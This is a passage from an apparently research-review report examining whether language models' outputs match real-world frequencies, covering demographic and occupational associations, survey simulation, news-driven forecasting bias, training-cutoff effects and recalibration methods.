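More recently, Soetan (2026) concluded in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* that a model's associations come mostly from the model and not from its text. The audit tested a 2019 model that was trained on hospital notes after general pretraining. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from real notes and measured how this changed the probabilities of words such as "refused", "agitated" and "agreed", compared with the same sentences about a white man.

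The word "refused" appears 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens in notes about Black patients, about twice the rate in notes about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability when the sentence described a Black woman. According to the audit, 21 of 32 statistically significant associations were the opposite of those in the notes, including 12 of 15 for Black patients.

If this were right, it would be important evidence against the idea that models copy their text, but the audit has serious problems. Soetan took each patient's race from the hospital's records, while the model learned from the notes. If a note doesn't mention that a patient is Black, the model can't learn from it that "refused" is more common in notes about Black patients.

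The word counts also seem to come from very little text. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, as expected from a sample of about 2,100 tokens. The rates for Hispanic patients fit a sample of about 2,400 tokens, and those for Black patients fit one of about 13,000. The audit compared only the direction of each difference, so tiny differences counted as much as large ones. Two of the contradictions depend on "agitated", which appears 4.6 times per 10,000 tokens for Black patients and 4.4 for white patients, a difference of about a third of an occurrence in 13,000 tokens. The paper's tables list only 17 significant associations, not 32.

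The findings on tuberculosis patients and the Pythia rankings are better evidence that models' associations can differ from counts of nearby words. Neither shows that the associations have no basis in the training text, because those counts leave out most of what a text says about a group.

### More women than the jobs employ

Jobs are easier to compare with the world, because governments publish the share of women in each occupation. An early study, *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021), compared GPT-2's output with American labour statistics. The output reflected the real skew between men and women in a given job, and was sometimes closer to an even split.

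Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found a much larger gap in ten later models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They had each model write 75 story openings about a person in each of 106 jobs, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters for 35 jobs, while men did so for only five. Averaged over all the jobs, the share of male characters was 14 to 29 percentage points below the real share of male workers, depending on the model.

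Despite this, the models kept much of the usual order, with men most common in the jobs that people associate with men. In all ten models, this order was closer to people's ratings of how masculine each job seems than to the real shares of men. Rank correlations were 0.46 to 0.74 with the ratings and 0.34 to 0.66 with the labour statistics.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign that models reflect stereotypes more than reality. That may be so, but the labour statistics are also less detailed than the ratings. For example, the statistics put writers and authors in one category, while people rated the two separately. A model that gave writers and authors different shares of men could therefore match the ratings but not the statistics, whatever the real shares are.

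The results show two separate errors. A model can get the average share of women right but exaggerate the differences between jobs, or it can get the differences right but overestimate the share of women in every job. The later models mainly made the second error, which an overall measure of "gender bias" could miss.

### Why tuning is the likelier cause

Copying human writing would probably produce too many men instead. In the same test, GPT-2 XL, a model from before intensive tuning became common, gave 82% of its stories a male main character. Chen, Zhan and colleagues argue from this contrast that tuning caused the surplus of women. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller than the other models and learned from different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

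*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) provides better evidence by following one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, through its training. The researchers asked each version to write stories about people in 15 jobs, without specifying their gender. They then used another model to infer the gender from the text and compared the results with 2025 American labour statistics.

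| Version | Odds of a woman relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
| After training on preferred answers | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

If the base model wrote about a woman 50% of the time, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise that to 76%. The differences between jobs remained large, and across the training stages the odds of a woman were over a thousand times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter. Tuning seems mainly to have raised the constant *a* in the earlier equation for a model's estimates, with log-odds in place of logarithms. This constant affects every job, and raising it doesn't change how closely the model follows the text or the world.

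The examples used in the first stage of tuning don't explain the shift. They contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of their mentions of the 15 jobs are about men. A model that copied how often each gender appears with a job would have shifted towards men. Tuning must have affected the stories in some other way. The model could have learned a style of storytelling in which the main character is usually a woman, or people could have preferred such stories when choosing between answers, but nobody has tested either explanation.

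However, tuning can't fully explain the result for OLMo 3, because its base model already wrote about women at a higher rate than their share in the labour statistics for nearly all of 84 jobs. Recent pretraining text may include stories written by tuned models, which would pass on the same tendencies, but this is also untested. The base model also received a first-person description to continue instead of an instruction to write a story, which could explain part of the jump from the base model to the first tuned version. The later versions all received the same prompt, and the differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty.

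Tuning has also had different effects in other models. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler and colleagues, 2024) compared how often gendered words appear alongside 220 job titles in the training text of an earlier OLMo model to the genders the model gave those jobs. According to Gadhia and colleagues' summary, the base model exaggerated the associations in its text, and instruction tuning partly reduced the gaps but kept the stereotypes. In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), instruction-tuned Llama models' job recommendations differed less by gender and country than those of base models.

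That last result shows why a less biased model isn't necessarily closer to population figures. Men and women work in different jobs, on average, so a model that recommends the same jobs to both is less biased by this measure but matches the labour statistics less well.

### Simulated people who all answer alike

Some researchers use models to simulate populations, for example by asking how a retired Mexican woman with little education would answer a survey. *Population Fidelity* tested this approach on models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, using four World Values Survey questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. It divided people into more than 600 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status.

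The study's accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between a group's real answers and the model's. The median score was 0.83. A baseline that gives every group the average answer of all the groups scored higher, between 0.85 and 0.92 depending on the question, and models rarely beat it.

A model that ignores group differences can score higher on accuracy than one that gets them right. Suppose 40% of people in half the groups say they are happy, compared with 60% in the other half. A model that answers 50% for every group is off by 10 points each time, so its accuracy is 0.90. A model that answers 55% and 75% gets the difference between the groups right but is off by 15 points each time, so its accuracy is 0.85. When groups differ from the overall average by less than the error in a model's average, accuracy mostly measures whether the model's average is right.

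The study therefore adds two other measures. One compares how much the groups differ in the model's answers with how much they differ in the survey. The models made the groups too similar in 43 of 52 cases, not counting the specially trained models and an older one included for reference. In the other nine cases, the models made the groups too different and usually got wrong which groups differ.

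The other measure, called structure, tests whether the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model's answers. Its median was 0.06, where 1 is perfect, so the models had learned very little about how the groups differ. Structure also compares only the size of differences, not their direction. In the example above, a model that answered 60% for the first half and 40% for the second would get a perfect structure score despite reversing the groups.

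Training on survey answers from one country didn't reliably help. Models trained on Mexican answers moved closer to the Mexican average, but their combined score for representing groups within Mexico fell slightly. A simulated survey could therefore get the national figure roughly right and still fail to show whether older Mexicans trust people less than younger ones do.

The study didn't count how often the training text mentions these groups, so it can't show whether textual salience caused the errors. Shrinkage towards the average would make the groups look too similar whatever the text contains.

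### Should a model's output mirror the population?

Researchers disagree about whether matching population figures is the right goal. Gadhia and colleagues use labour statistics as a reference point but say explicitly that they are not a target. Hansen and colleagues write that there is no clear ideal distribution for mentions of groups in training text. One reason is that matching population shares could make small groups disappear. Pacific Islanders are 0.19% of Americans, so a set of 1,000 invented patients that matched the population would include about two.

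The case for mirroring the population is that someone would have to choose and justify any other shares. Without the population as a standard, a developer could replace one distortion with another. Chen, Zhan and colleagues raise this concern about the surplus of women, which could challenge old stereotypes but also create new ones and misrepresent who does which work.

The case against matching population figures is that they partly result from past exclusion. If employers kept women out of a profession for decades, its current share of women reflects that, and a model that reproduces the share everywhere helps make it seem normal. Kirk and colleagues take a middle position. They think models clearly shouldn't make existing inequalities worse, but leave open what models should aim for beyond that.

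Much of this disagreement goes away if we ask what the output is for.

Suppose a health service asks what share of people with diabetes are Hispanic, so that it can print enough leaflets in Spanish. By the rough calculation above, the answer is about 25%. A model that matched the share of mentions in the Pile would answer 9%, and one that gave each of the five groups an equal share would answer 20%. Either answer would leave the service with too few leaflets. For estimates like this, a model should give the population figure, even if the reasons behind it are unjust.

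**Stories and images.** Suppose 15% of engineers are women and a school asks a model for five stories about engineers. If each engineer has a 15% chance of being a woman, there is a 44% chance that all five stories will be about men (0.85⁵). If men and women are equally likely, the chance is 3%. Neither set of stories is false, because a story about a female engineer doesn't imply that most engineers are women. The school could reasonably prefer equal odds to encourage girls to consider engineering, or realistic odds to show children what the profession is like now. A model that nearly always chooses the same gender for a job serves neither purpose.

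**Decisions about individuals.** Suppose 1,000 people apply for engineering jobs, 150 of them women, and 20% of each sex are qualified. An employer who hires every qualified applicant will hire 30 women and 170 men. Women will make up 15% of the new engineers because they made up 15% of the applicants, even though they were as likely to be qualified as the men. The share of engineers who are women therefore doesn't show what share of women would be good engineers. If a model rates a woman's application lower because few engineers are women, it treats the first share as evidence of the second and penalizes her because few other women applied.

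Medical decisions are harder, because a disease can really be more common in one group, and a doctor who ignores this may miss it. Hansen and colleagues accept that using associations between groups and diseases can improve care. But a model can do harm if it exaggerates these associations or uses them when the symptoms already point to the answer.

Zack and colleagues tested this by changing only the patient's race and gender in 19 teaching cases, chosen because the likely diagnoses should be the same for everyone. In one, a sexually active teenager has a sore throat caused by mononucleosis, a common viral infection. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first every time the patient was white, but for only 84% of the Black men and 64% of the Hispanic and Asian men. Otherwise it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. Across the cases, GPT-4 wasn't consistently better at identifying a disease in the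 groups where it is more common, so these differences don't look like a sensible use of base rates.

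## Does news coverage distort models' forecasts?

News coverage distorts small models' forecasts a lot, mostly by making events seem too likely. The strongest forecasting systems now do about as well as professional forecasters, so any distortion in their forecasts must be much smaller, though existing comparisons could miss a small one.

News coverage can affect a forecast in more ways than it can affect an estimate of how common diabetes is, because a forecasting system usually searches the news before it answers.

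### How a forecasting system works

Suppose someone asks whether OpenAI will file to sell shares to the public before a certain date. Most systems that answer such questions follow similar steps. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, used this version:

1. A language model reads the question, along with the rules for what counts as a "yes", and writes five search queries.
2. A search program finds the 20 most similar articles from the 60 days before the forecast date.
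3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system keeps up to ten of the best.
4. The model summarises those articles as bullet points.
5. The model lists reasons for "no" and for "yes", weighs them and states a probability. It does this five times, and the system takes the median.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs simpler bots for comparison. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, these bots generally do one internet search, forecast five times from the same prompt and combine the answers.

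News coverage can influence a forecast through the model's training data, before the model searches for anything. That data contains far more about companies that went bankrupt than about the many that stayed in business on a given day. A search then adds recent articles about the company, many of them written only because someone thought it might be in trouble.

Coverage also influences which questions people ask. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes up to three questions from each news article. If the question is whether an event reported in the article will happen, the answer will usually be yes, because newspapers seldom report that nothing happened. Questions that people write in advance about possibilities in the news more often resolve to no.

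The share of yes answers depends on who chose the questions. It was 33% for the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 29% for the 1,499 computer-generated questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), and 15% for the 500 questions that Lu and Zhang used.

### More articles, higher forecasts

Lu and Zhang tested two small models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Hermes 3 with 8 billion. About two thirds of their questions came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Prices there can serve as forecasts, because a bet that pays $1 if an event happens tends to trade near the probability that traders give the event.

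The table shows the results with and without news articles. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. Ordering again measures how well the forecasts rank the questions, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no articles | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.71 |
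| Qwen, with articles | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, with fewer articles and a prompt that stresses base rates | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.74 |
| Hermes, no articles | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.72 |
| Hermes, with articles | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.75 |
| Always answering 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.127 | – |
| Market prices | – | 0.074 | – |

Always answering 0.15 beat every model, though nobody knew in advance that 15% of the questions would resolve yes. But always answering 0.30, close to the usual share of yes resolutions on Metaculus, would have scored 0.150 and still beaten them all.

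The articles contained useful information, because they slightly improved the ordering. They made the Brier scores worse by raising the forecasts too much. We can separate this effect with an identity:

Brier score = (average forecast − share of yes)² + variance of (forecast − outcome)

The first term rose from 0.032 to 0.116 when Qwen read the articles, which accounts for about nine tenths of the increase in its Brier score. For Hermes, the rise in this term accounts for all of the increase.

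Lu and Zhang also report that the average forecast was 0.20 for questions with no retained articles and 0.46 for those with three to five. This is weaker evidence because the two groups contain different questions. An event that is about to happen may get more coverage, which would make a higher forecast reasonable. The table compares the same 500 questions with and without a search, so differences between questions can't explain its results.

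In another experiment, a model was told to write five invented news articles for each question, giving equal weight to developments pointing towards yes and towards no. Adding these to the articles the system could find raised the three forecasters' average forecasts by 0.03 to 0.07 and made all three Brier scores worse.

This doesn't quite show that the models treat media attention itself as evidence. If an event has a 15% chance, an article that gives both sides equal weight makes it look more likely than it is. Other articles weren't balanced. One, for a question about whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent, reported financial irregularities, subpoenas and a shortfall in its reserves, so a model that raised its forecast after reading it was responding to what the article said. But a simple pull towards 50% can't explain the change in ordinary Qwen, whose average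 forecast rose from 0.49 to about 0.53.

Reading many articles together seems to be part of the problem. When the researchers had Qwen forecast from each article separately and took the median, its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222. They also found large errors where real news suggested the wrong outcome, such as reports of an apology letter from Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to Donald Trump.

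Both models are far weaker than those in current forecasting systems, so these figures are a poor guide to how much coverage distorts forecasts today.

### Subjects where news helps or hurts

News helped larger models on some subjects. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) gave four models 150 questions about events in the first half of 2025, with and without ten snippets of earlier news. The table shows how often the models' yes-or-no answers were correct.

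| Subject | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |

Each subject had only 25 questions, so one question changes a single model's score by four points. The average losses in technology and entertainment are fairly large, but they come entirely from the three older models, since GPT-5 never did worse with news.

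The paper also gives Brier scores, but some of them can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly without news. If it gave each answer it chose a probability of at least 50%, its Brier score could be at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, but the paper gives 0.40. The prompt asked for an answer and a "confidence", and the scoring treated that confidence as the probability of yes. A correct "no" with 85% confidence would have been scored as an 85% chance of yes.

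The paper's examples show how news can mislead a model. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model predicted they would not, citing precedent and political obstacles. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it changed its answer to yes, but the tariffs never reached that level.

Another question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news articles, the model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. When given search results, which were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it answered as if the question were about the show. The more prominent meaning of the name replaced the right one because it dominated the search results.

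These cases were chosen to illustrate errors, so they don't show how often news misleads models. Models also usually revise their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrives, according to EvolveCast, a study cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026). A model can both start with a forecast that is too high because of what it has read and fail to lower it enough when the news changes.

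### Forecasts about the war in Ukraine

The most direct evidence about slanted coverage concerns conflict. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) used 111 Polymarket questions related to Ukraine. Of these, 65 were about whether one side would control a certain place by a certain date, and only three of those resolved yes. The other 46 were about diplomacy and related matters, such as negotiations and sanctions.

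Three models predicted what each market's price would be up to a week later. When they saw only a description of the market and its current price, their predictions for the territorial questions were on average 2.0 percentage points above the later price. Adding English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments raised the average overestimate to 3.4 points. The increase was clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

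These errors are probably larger when compared with what happened. Khandoga and colleagues measured the models' 3.4-point error against Polymarket prices, which were themselves 3.5 points too high compared with the outcomes. They describe the two errors as nearly matching, but the errors should add up to about 7 points.

The paper's main result is that when the English material pushed a forecast towards capture, the push was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. This is less striking than it sounds, because 62 of the 65 territorial markets ended without a capture, and the price of a bet on something that doesn't happen must eventually fall to zero. Even random upward pushes would probably have been wrong more than half the time. The same problem affects the researchers' control, a newer Gemini model whose training text covered the outcomes. Its upward pushes were wrong about as often as the other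 models', which the researchers take as evidence that the English material caused the errors.

The other comparisons are better evidence. The English material did no comparable damage to the diplomatic forecasts, so extra text alone doesn't explain the problem. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced all three models' upward bias on the territorial questions, but it didn't make every model more accurate, and it made the diplomatic forecasts worse. This suggests that the choice of sources matters as well as the amount of coverage. Of the 16,457 English articles in the collection, 89% came from Western media and 2% from Ukrainian outlets.

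Too much optimism can also raise forecasts. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models leaned towards good outcomes, while two Anthropic models leaned towards bad ones. Training after pretraining made Llama models more optimistic but reduced the bias in Qwen models, so the bias doesn't come only from the pretraining text. Optimism should raise forecasts of good events and lower forecasts of bad ones, whereas heavy coverage could raise both. Optimism is therefore unlikely to explain high forecasts that a company will fail. A good test would compare good and bad events that get equal coverage.

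Disasters would be another natural subject, since the press covers some kinds much more than others, but there seems to be no similar study of them.

### How much could the best systems still be affected?

The best forecasting bots have improved very quickly. In summer 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

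For a question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of −20 means the bots gave the right answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less.

Bots have also done well against larger groups of people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on August 20 and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second when the contest ended in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026), the first time an AI had won the cup.

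These results rule out a large distortion, but not a small one. If an event has probability p, the professionals say p and the bots say q, the bots' expected loss is

100 × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

If the true probability is 15% and the bots forecast 49%, Qwen's average after it read the news, they would lose about 26 points per question. But if the true probability is 30% and they forecast 35%, they would lose only about 0.6 points. The spring comparison had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so it couldn't have detected a loss that small. It also couldn't detect a bias the bots share with the professionals, who read the news too.

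In the spring results, the bots scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and +3.5 on numerical ones. This is a slight hint that they tend to predict that reported possibilities will happen, since that tendency would mainly hurt their scores on yes-or-no questions. But Metaculus warns that these samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

Another comparison uses ForecastBench, a test with questions from betting markets and questions based on published data. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Critics have objected that forecasters can see the current price on the market questions. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than they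 would have by copying that price, and none demonstrably beat it.

*Not So Fast* adds an example about the Federal Reserve. The paper is by Good Judgment, which has an interest in the result because it provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts in response to prominent news because the Fed had given no signal, and they were right. An AI system that follows market prices would have moved with the market. Such a system might have no coverage bias of its own, but it would reproduce the market's bias, including the 3.5 points on Ukrainian territory.

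Despite these risks, good systems seem to benefit from searching. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a test on future events in which removing search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. In Metaculus's spring tournament, however, bots using DeepSeek-R1 with a news search had no statistically clear advantage over one that did no research. DeepSeek-R1 was more than a year old by then, and the bots using it were simpler than the leading ones.

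### Why recent months are thin in training text

Training text also underrepresents recent events. People keep writing about a month for years after it ends, but a model's training text stops at a certain date, known as its cutoff, so it contains only the first reactions to the latest events.

Suppose that half of everything people will ever write about an event appears within a year, half of the rest within the next year, and so on. Training text would then contain about 6% of the eventual total if it ended one month after the event, 16% after three months, and 75% after two years. A model that judged how often events happen by the amount of text about them would underestimate how much had happened recently.

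A model might also misjudge the date. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues studied this in OLMo 2, whose training data ends in December 2023 (*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, 2026). They counted phrases such as "In 2015" in samples of its pretraining text. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. When they prompted the base models to state the current year, the average answers ranged from 2011 to 2016. After instruction tuning, the models answered 2023.

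The years in the tuning examples partly caused this correction. When the researchers removed all examples containing numbers of 1,000 or more, the tuned model's answer was 2021. Shifting the years in the examples by a fixed amount shifted the model's answer by about the same amount.

A different question showed that the base models had learned a much better sense of the date. The researchers gave them phrases such as "In 2019 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is", "will be"). They treated the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's current year. Across 13 base models, that year differed from the cutoff by an average of only 0.85 years. It was too early for eight models and too late for one, which fits the idea that the training data covers the last months before the cutoff thinly,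 although some of the error comes from rounding to whole years.

So pretraining can produce a model that names 2016 as the current year but uses verb tenses as if it were 2023 or 2024. The tenses writers use with each year are a much better guide to the present than how often they mention that year.

Telling a model the date doesn't fully solve the problem. A small OLMo 2 model was tuned on examples that stated the year. When a prompt gave a new year, the model stated it correctly in 94.6% of cases but changed its verb tenses to match in only 1.7%. Larger models didn't reliably do better on tenses. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 matched them to the new year in 53% of cases, but the 9-billion-parameter version did so in only 1.1%, although it always stated the new year correctly. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether this inconsistency affects forecasts.

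Models can also give outdated answers when they know about a later change. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units. When questions about units absorbed by others gave no date, 12 of the models gave only the old information in 89% to 100% of their answers. The other four, including Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 6% to 70% of theirs, and this range fell to between 0% and 38% when the prompt gave a date after the reform. Many of the models knew about the reform and could give the new information when a question named it. The paper suggests that the large amount of older text in the training data may be responsible, but it didn't measure that data.

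A developer's stated cutoff is a rough guide to which events a model has information about. The model may have little information about the months just before the cutoff, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the model may also have some about events a few months after it.

Confusion about the date can cause serious forecasting errors. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that bots have repeatedly treated open questions as already settled and given nearly certain answers. It also describes Daily Oracle, a test in which models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Some of that decline would occur even if every month had equal coverage, because the world changes after training ends. Giving the models news articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

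## What brings models closer to real-world frequencies?

Giving a model the right base rate helps more than telling it to think about base rates. The leading models can now combine a rate given in the prompt with new evidence almost exactly, so the harder problem is usually finding the right rate for the case. For many forecasts, nobody publishes such a rate. In those cases, it helps to use past outcomes to correct the model's estimates or train the model, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones.

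### Replacing a wrong base rate

The cheapest methods adjust the probability a model states and leave the model itself alone. Suppose a model weighs the evidence about a case correctly but starts from the wrong base rate. By Bayes' rule, its stated odds are the odds it started from multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Dividing by the odds it started from and multiplying by the true ones gives

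corrected odds = stated odds × (true prior odds / implicit prior odds)

The implicit prior is the probability the model started from, whether or not its output includes that probability. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of having a disease because it implicitly assumed that 10% of such patients have it, when only 1% do. The model's odds are 1, the true prior odds are 1/99 and the implicit prior odds are 1/9. The corrected odds are 1 × (1/99) / (1/9) = 1/11, or a probability of 8.3%.

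Counting people gives the same result. Evidence that raises a probability from 10% to 50% has a likelihood ratio of 9, like a positive result from a test that catches 90% of cases and flags 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people of whom 10 are ill, this test will flag 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones, so 8.3% of the 108 people flagged are ill.

The corrected answer is right only if we know the implicit prior and the model has weighed the evidence correctly. GPT-4 did not weigh the evidence correctly in the medical estimates described earlier. For the heart condition, its estimate before the test was already right, so the correction would leave its estimate after the test at 69%, far above the 2–11% that the literature supports. For pneumonia, it estimated 72% before the test and 95% after. Replacing the 72% with the supported 25–42% would lower the 95% to between 71% and 84%. The literature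 supports 46–65% after the test, so the correction would fix only part of the error.

The model's implicit prior is also hard to find. A researcher can ask the model for an estimate before giving it the evidence, but the model may not start from that estimate when it sees the whole case. Token probabilities are no better a source, because "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", as Gao and colleagues put it in their study's title.

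A model may also give its prior more weight in some contexts than in others. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) examines what models predict when the context provides little information. Their predictions behave like the frequency of each token in the training text, raised to a power, times the effect of the context. The power is higher when the context is less informative. This finding is about tokens, but if a prior about events behaved the same way, the formula would give wrong answers. If the model in the example gave its 10% prior only half its proper weight in log-odds, it would start from odds of 1/3 and give an answer of 75%. The formula would change that to 21%, but the right answer would still be 8.3%.

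One way around this is to have the model judge only the evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that asks a model to rate, from 0 to 10, how typical the search results would be if the event were going to happen. In a separate call, it asks for the same rating assuming the event won't happen. The system can then combine the evidence with a prior from elsewhere, but someone still has to decide how many times likelier evidence rated 8 is than evidence rated 4.

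### Recalibrating on past outcomes

Recalibration doesn't require any theory about where an error came from. It compares a model's past probabilities with what happened and fits a rule for adjusting new ones. A common rule, Platt scaling, is

log-odds(new) = a × log-odds(old) + b

Here b moves every forecast up or down, while a stretches forecasts away from 50% or pulls them towards it. Replacing a base rate is the special case in which a is 1 and b is the gap between the true and implicit priors in log-odds, which is −2.4 in the example above. Recalibration fits both numbers to outcomes, so they also reflect errors in how the model weighs evidence.

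Rescaling a model's probabilities can make them much more accurate. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to seven models. Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models that hadn't been trained on the task, and by 0.001 to 0.007 for the three that had. Most of the untrained models' disadvantage therefore came from how their probabilities were scaled. But a trained model still had the best score after all seven were rescaled (0.171, compared with 0.200 for Claude Opus 5), so training had also improved predictions in ways that rescaling did not.

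Moving forecasts away from 50% can matter as much as raising or lowering them all. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, found that Platt scaling improved its forecasts mainly by pushing them towards 0% or 100%. Doubling the log-odds, for instance, turns 30% into 16% and 70% into 84%. The biggest improvements came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, which had been too cautious. By contrast, the small models that read news articles gave forecasts that were too high on average.

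Platt scaling with a positive slope can't change which of two events a model considers more likely, so it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) shows that well-calibrated predictions can still be inaccurate. Recalibration often cut the calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, while the Brier scores stayed high.

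### Moving a correction to new questions

A correction fitted to one set of questions partly reflects how often the answer in that set was yes. In the forecasting tests described earlier, the share of yes answers was 33% for Metaculus's spring questions and 15% for Lu and Zhang's. Suppose a correction works perfectly on the first set, and the second set differs only in that fewer of its events happen. The corrected odds for the second set then need to be multiplied by (15/85) / (33/67), or 0.36, which lowers a forecast of 50% to 26%. Nobody knows the share of yes answers in advance, though past questions from the same source give some idea.

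Corrections sometimes fail to transfer. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied a fixed Platt correction from an earlier system to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search, which made the Brier score 1.7% worse. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* fits a separate offset for each source of questions, because its model was overconfident on some sources and underconfident on others. This is sensible, but it needs enough resolved questions from every source, so it can't correct forecasts for a new source.

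Yuan and colleagues had more success with a method that uses the forecaster's reasoning:

1. For each question, a model writes related ones, such as the opposite outcome, the alternatives and easier or harder versions of the same event.
2. GPT-5.1 forecasts each of them separately and explains its reasoning.
3. A smaller model reads all the forecasts and explanations together and revises the probabilities.

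The smaller model was trained to be accurate, to make related forecasts consistent and to stay fairly close to the original forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without access to the reasoning. Averaging ten forecasts of the original question improved the score by 6.6%, so repeated forecasting alone can provide much of the benefit. The test questions were newer than the training questions but came from the same benchmark, so the results show that the method works on new events but not whether it works on new kinds of question.

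*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) trained a calibrator on both human forecasts and outcomes. The calibrator improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and transferred better than Platt scaling. The human forecasts scored 0.061, so using them directly would be better when they are available for the question.

### Telling a model to start from base rates

A prompt is easier to change than a calibration rule, and it can tell a model to start with how often similar things have happened, as good human forecasters often do. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave 100 questions to four models from 2024 with 38 prompts, including a baseline that only asked for a probability. The table shows how some of the other prompts changed the Brier score relative to the baseline.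 Lower scores are better, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 | +0.028 |

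The improvements from the two base-rate prompts were statistically significant only in the simpler analysis, which treats about 390 forecasts as independent although they come from the same 100 questions and four models. In the main analysis, which accounts for this overlap, only the two harmful prompts had clear effects. Even if the improvements are real, they are small. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

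The prompt about Bayesian reasoning probably made forecasts worse by pushing them further from 50% without giving the models better information. The forecasts were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt. A second study combined the more promising prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, but no combination reliably improved the forecasts.

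When a prompt tells a model to start from the base rate, the model still has to supply that rate, so the instruction won't help if the model has the wrong one. A small model seemed to do better with Lu and Zhang's base-rate prompt, but they reduced the number of articles at the same time.

Other changes to the prompt have mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning made the effect of fame negligible when larger models compared rivers or cities. Hiding neighbourhoods' names removed the penalty, but it also removed most of the useful information about crime.

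### Giving a model the rate

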